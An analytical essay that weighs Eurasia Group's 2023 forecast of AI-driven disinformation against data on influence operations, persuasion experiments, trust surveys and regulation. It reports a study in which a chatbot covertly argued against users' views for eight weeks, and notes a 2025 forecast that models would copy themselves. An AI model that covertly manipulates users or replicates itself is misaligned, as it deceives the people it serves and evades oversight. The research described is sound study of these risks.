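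This comes closest to confirming "newly empowered" Russian operations in 2023, because the site produced more propaganda with no loss of quality. But it only compares one site with its own past, and the operators might have been planning to expand anyway. Volume also had little to do with the success of the site's best-known falsehood, that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid. The claim came with forged documents and spread because politicians in Washington repeated it.

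The influence operations that OpenAI caught after the forecast did poorly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that none of the five operations in the company's first report, in 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A very successful operation might have avoided detection, though it is hard to see how one could influence millions of people without anybody noticing the posts.

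### Whether supply was ever the constraint

In their October 2023 article *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier explained why content that is cheap to produce might change little. They responded to fears that generative AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

On quantity, they argued that falsehoods were already abundant online and that most people saw few of them. A small minority, often strongly partisan or distrustful of institutions, consumes most of them. These people seek falsehoods out and already had more than they could read. If demand and attention limit misinformation, making more of it mainly produces posts without an audience. On quality, they argued that anyone could already make a convincing fake with ordinary editing software, yet most people who spread falsehoods don't bother, because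 their audience doesn't require it. Tailoring a message to someone requires data about that person and a way to reach them, and political messages aimed at narrow groups have often worked little better than general ones.

The AMMeBa data fit the argument about quality well. If a lack of realism had held misinformation back, false captions on real photographs should have lost ground to generated images as soon as image generators became free.

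Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested a similar idea in late 2024. They reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *Wired* and found that half were made without intent to deceive. For the other half, they estimated that the same deception without AI would usually have cost no more than a few hundred dollars, enough to hire a video editor or an impersonator.

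That sum is trivial for a political party or a government, but not for a teenager with a grudge, who would also need an accomplice. Eurasia Group's argument was about people like that teenager, "anyone minimally tech-savvy". Like other incident lists, the sample leaves out deepfakes that nobody noticed.

Neither work fully covers what is new about language models. Unlike a doctored photograph, a chatbot can answer questions and argue back for as long as the other person is willing to continue.

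### Persuasion in experiments and in the field

Chatbots have become extremely good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had them discuss it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and asked again. They didn't tell participants whether the other party was a person or an AI. The AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared the topics and stood to win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

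The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced it to write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been able to practice against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Eurasia Group expected volume to overwhelm people across a society, and something a little like that happens within a single conversation.

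Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior as well as opinion. The forecast specifically predicted bots that promote conspiracy theories, and these are plausible too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and the models shifted belief in both directions. But arguing for the theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote, and later corrections undid the change in belief.

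Nearly all of these models are much newer than the forecast. Tadepalli cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI was on average about as persuasive as people. That would still have been enough for a cheap bot army to influence people in 2023, if it could get their attention.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing persuasion under everyday conditions. In the study, 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single conversation moved it by 21.

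The most likely explanation is that experiments expose people to arguments they would rarely encounter otherwise. Researchers pay participants to read long, dense arguments about a policy they may hardly have considered before. Outside experiments, people seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot, and they can change the subject when they do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but considers being persuasive easier than getting someone's attention, which has to come first. Bots on social media have a further disadvantage because they mostly post messages instead of holding conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model.

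A few campaigns tried chatbots on real voters in the 2026 midterms. According to Tadepalli, one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the people it texted. Among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months after their conversations with an AI, its effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If everyone who replied to the campaign had shifted by the initial 12.9 points, the average shift across all the voters texted would have been about 0.2 points, and most of that would not have lasted.

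The cost of reaching people also offsets much of the saving from automation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) counted both the cost of getting voters to receive a message and the chance that they would accept it. By their estimate, which Simon reports, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but it is much smaller than the collapse in cost that "low-cost armies" of bots suggests.

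Tadepalli goes further, concluding that AI persuasion isn't working in the real world at all. Part of the argument is that Republicans paid for most of the AI-made ads in the midterms, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This proves little, because Republicans might have done even worse without the ads, and ads differ from conversations. Linch (2026) is more cautious in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, writing that present systems "probably" don't out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory and that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its skills in mathematics or cybersecurity.

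An effect of even one percentage point could decide a close election if it applied to everyone who uses a popular chatbot. But the covert method in the eight-week experiment requires control of the chatbot, and the trolls and fringe campaigns in Eurasia Group's forecast lack the control that the companies running these systems have.

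## Trust, regulation and the authors' own verdict

Eurasia Group also predicted that trust would "erode further" in 2023. Part of that claim can be checked against surveys that asked the same questions before and after ChatGPT came out. Trust in news did not change over the forecast year, while Americans' trust in their government dipped and then recovered.

### Trust in news and government

Every year the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, asks people in more than forty countries whether they trust most news most of the time. In 2023, 40% said they did, down from 42% the year before. The institute polls people at the start of the year, when ChatGPT was only about two months old, so the fall is weak evidence of the predicted erosion. The institute said the fall reversed, in many countries, gains that news organizations had made during the Covid-19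 pandemic.

YouGov carried out the next survey, which covers the forecast year, in January and February 2024, according to Editor & Publisher's *Data on digital news publishing from around the world*. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2024 Digital News Report* (2024) shows that trust was again 40%. It was still 40% in 2025. Trust in individual countries changed more than the average. Greece had the lowest trust in 2023, at 19%, after a year of heated arguments about press freedom, but trust there then rose to 23%.

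The share of respondents concerned about what is real and what is fake in online news rose from 56% to 59% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and reached 72% in the United States. The Reuters Institute (2024) names AI-generated content as one contributor to concern about misinformation. This partly supports Eurasia Group's forecast, but people can worry more about fakes without trusting news organizations less. Worry may even lead some people back to outlets they know.

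The longest series on trust in government is American. Bell (2025) reports in *Public Trust in Government* that the share of Americans who trust Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time" was 20% in May 2022, 16% in June 2023, 22% in May 2024 and 17% in September 2025. The drop in June 2023 was consistent with the forecast, but by May 2024 trust was slightly higher than it had been before ChatGPT. Changes of a few points between single polls are also partly sampling noise.

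Between May 2024 and September 2025, trust in the government rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans and fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats. Both groups had access to the same AI tools, but Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. Since the 1970s, supporters of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more than their opponents have.

Most of the long decline also happened well before generative AI. Trust was 77% in 1964 and fell during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal to about a quarter of Americans by 1980. It recovered for a while after the September 11 attacks in 2001, but the average of successive polls has stayed between 15% and 24% since 2010. The forecast was that trust would "erode further," but it already had little room to fall.

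Even a steep fall in trust in 2023 would not have shown that AI was responsible, because inflation, the war in Gaza and the usual political fights could also have lowered it. Generative AI reached most of the world at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of countries to compare. A better test would be to show AI fakes to randomly chosen people and measure their trust afterwards, or to compare similar communities that had seen many fakes with ones that had seen few. Something else might also have raised trust in news and hidden a small loss due to AI. The surveys do rule out a large, general collapse in trust in news during 2023. They don't cover the whole claim, because Eurasia Group was also writing about "social cohesion" and "commerce", and neither series measures whether people trust each other or the companies they buy from.

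Experts' views of risk are not evidence of this kind, though they are sometimes presented as if they were. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, experts and leaders from business, government and academia ranked misinformation and disinformation second among the risks for the next two years. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th over two years but fifth over ten. The Forum suggests that they see AI's own risks as distant, or count them under other headings such as misinformation.

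These are opinions about what might happen, and they depend on how the Forum asks. When respondents had to choose the single biggest risk for 2026, AI came eighth, with 4% of the votes, far above its place in the two-year ranking. Some respondents have probably also read Eurasia Group's reports, so their agreement is weak corroboration.

### Guardrails in 2023

The forecast's complaint that America had let AI spread "without guardrails" was mostly fair as a description of American law in January 2023. Congress had passed no law restricting generative AI, but prosecutors and victims could use older laws against fraud and defamation, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests.

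China was further ahead on regulation. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-made or AI-altered media, took effect on January 10, 2023, a week after the forecast. Companies had to label content that might mislead the public, and those offering face- or voice-editing tools had to tell users to get consent from the people they were imitating. A second set of rules, in force from August 15, covered generative AI services open to the public. Services that could influence public opinion had to undergo security assessments, and content had to be in line with "core socialist values".

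These rules were binding, but they are a poor counterexample to the forecast. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't stop Beijing's influence operations abroad. At home, they help the government exert the tighter control that Eurasia Group predicted.

The American measures of 2023 were much softer. In July, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test their models before release and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Biden's executive order of October 30 went further, using the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. But that requirement didn't start until 2024, so in 2023 the order bound federal agencies but no AI companies. On marking AI content,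 it mainly called for guidance.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act that December, but the law did not enter into force until August 2024.

Europe did use other laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring, until OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. The case was about privacy and had little to do with disinformation. From late August, the EU's Digital Services Act required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The fake recording of Michal Šimečka still spread in Slovakia a month later, partly on Telegram, which these duties did not cover.

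Eurasia Group (2024) listed the American, Bletchley and EU steps, though not China's rules, and concluded that AI breakthroughs were outpacing them. That was about right for generative AI companies outside China, because governments in 2023 mostly promised rules or asked for good behavior.

Since then, the United States and the EU have diverged on regulation. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. In the EU, the AI Act's transparency duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Breaking them can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026), a briefing by Luxembourg's industry federation. The same maximum applies to makers of general-purpose models who break their own obligations. The duties on organizations that use AI, which include disclosing deepfakes, have applied since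 August, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal* (2026). Companies that build generators must also put a machine-readable mark on their systems' output, but an amending law, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates to July 27, gave some of them extra time. Systems already on the market by August had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so that grace period has just ended.

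The EU AI Act's disclosure rules mainly restrain companies, parties and others who have something to lose from a fine. A party that released an ad like Civic Platform's, with the Polish prime minister's cloned voice, would now have to disclose the fake. But the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, probably including many of the trolls in Eurasia Group's forecast, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore the rules. FEDIL adds that content published before the rules took effect needs no label.

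### Bremmer's grading of the forecast

Ian Bremmer graded all ten of the 2023 risks the week before the 2024 report came out. He called the AI forecast the one "furthest ahead of the curve", saying that very few political leaders had been thinking about AI's disruptive power a year earlier and that it was now a central concern in every region. He didn't mention the Turing test, the Spanish or Polish elections, bot armies or stock selloffs.

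Bremmer described the political harms as still to come, writing that AI "will enable disinformation on a massive scale", fuel mistrust, and empower demagogues and autocrats. He and Cliff Kupchan had predicted almost exactly that for 2023, but he didn't acknowledge that he had moved the deadline.

He treated oil, which he rated the biggest miss, very differently. He reported that the price had peaked just under $95 a barrel, short of the predicted $100, and had lately traded between $75 and $80. He also conceded that the inflation forecast had "mainly missed the mark". He was willing to admit errors, but the AI forecast had no resolution criteria, so he could choose what to count. If he and Kupchan had predicted a fall in the Reuters Institute's figure, he would have had to report another miss.

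Bremmer has a case, because clients pay a risk consultancy to tell them what to watch, and a warning is most useful before everyone else gives it. Ranking generative AI as the world's third-biggest risk, weeks after ChatGPT's release, was a bold choice that has held up well. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023), published eight days later, shows how unusual it was. Its respondents thought the top risks for 2023 included energy, the cost of living, inflation, food and cyberattacks on infrastructure. The comparison slightly favors Eurasia Group, because those respondents answered in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

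A forecast can also seem wrong because people heeded its warning. If governments and platforms had prepared for AI disinformation in time, there would have been less of it, and Bremmer would deserve credit. This can explain only a little of what happened in 2023, because few of the new rules outside China were binding that year. Newsrooms and technology companies may have prepared on their own, but Bremmer did not make this argument.

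Leaders' attention to AI is good evidence that Bremmer picked an important subject, but much weaker evidence that the predicted harm occurred. Leaders may worry about a danger that never arrives, and they had many other reasons to notice AI in 2023, including ChatGPT's popularity and public warnings from AI researchers. They also worried about different things. The Bletchley meeting dealt mostly with the most capable future models, and disinformation was one item among several. Bremmer and Kupchan made a different and much riskier prediction than that AI would be on every leader's agenda.

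Bremmer also cited the UN's interest in AI to support his forecast, though he was part of that effort. He wrote that the UN was "on the case now too" but did not mention in that column that he had joined its new advisory body on AI. The 2024 Top Risks report disclosed this a week later. His seat is no reason to doubt his sincerity, and the UN may have chosen him partly because he had seen the issue early.

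### How the claim changed after 2023

Eurasia Group kept AI on its list, though in lower places and with a different threat each time. In 2024 it came fourth, as "Ungoverned AI". Bremmer and Kupchan now saw the main threat as a failure of governance, because political compromise would produce weak rules, leaders would lose interest, companies and countries would abandon voluntary promises, and the technology would improve too fast. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Bremmer's grading a week earlier, when he treated leaders' attention as the main proof of success.

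Disinformation was still one of the two main dangers in the 2024 version, along with the spread of advanced AI to new countries and companies. Eurasia Group expected generative AI to disrupt elections "on an unprecedented scale" and thought it more likely than anything else to cause a crisis in global democracy. It admitted that much of the misinformation about the war between Israel and Hamas had spread without AI. Even so, its forecast again included bot armies, this time amplifying fake pictures and audio from war zones.

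In that entry, the authors expected GPT-5 in 2024, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. Their broader forecast for 2024 could not be proved wrong, because they wrote that AI "may or may not have a disruptive impact on markets or geopolitics" that year but would sooner or later.

At the end of 2024, GZERO Media wrote that AI had distorted politics in Romania and South Korea as well as Pakistan, but that the technologies "remain in their infancy" and far greater disruptions were "surely still ahead". Romania was the most serious case, because the constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. But the intelligence files that the government released dealt mainly with coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, and AI's role is unclear. The word "infancy" also fits badly with a forecast that had called 2023 the tipping point. GZERO Media did not say whether governance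 had faltered, which was the entry's main claim. It disclosed that Willis Sparks had contributed to the Top Risks reports for twenty years, so the review was another self-assessment.

AI fell to eighth place in 2025, under the title "AI unbound". Eurasia Group (2025) predicted that models would act on their own and even copy themselves, while most governments chose lighter regulation. It acknowledged that the EU, the Council of Europe and the UN had completed some governance projects in 2024, but did not expect these to keep pace with the technology.

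GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* called this the hardest of the ten risks to evaluate, because so much AI development happens out of view, and said the forecast "may have been a bit early". That verdict seems too harsh on regulation and too vague on the rest. The prediction of lighter regulation held up in the United States, where Trump revoked Biden's order within weeks. Yet GZERO Media based its verdict on China's success in getting the Trump administration to allow chip exports and on the Communist Party's ability to manage AI's effects on its politics, neither of which has much to do with whether governments regulated AI lightly.

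In January 2026, AI ranked eighth again, under the title "AI eats its users". Eurasia Group (2026) now attributed the threat to the business models of AI companies, which need revenue to satisfy investors and would repeat social media's mistakes "only faster and at greater scale". Its summary of the list described the near-term danger as the decline of "thinking, feeling, and social humans" (Eurasia Group, 2026).

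"Weapons of mass disruption" warned in 2023 that demagogues, autocrats and trolls would use cheap tools on the public, whereas the 2026 theory is that the companies that own the tools are harming their own customers. The new theory fits Bremmer's old theme of concentrated power better. It also avoids the problem that bots struggle to attract attention, because people open a chatbot by choice.

A risk's rank depends on what else is on the list, and Trump's return to office added several competing risks, so AI's fall from third place to eighth doesn't mean that Eurasia Group thinks it has become less dangerous. Bremmer has been much more consistent about regulation than about which harms to expect. In September 2026, in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, Bremmer (2026) still considered governance too slow, and he thought the United States and China were heading for confrontation over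 AI instead of cooperation.
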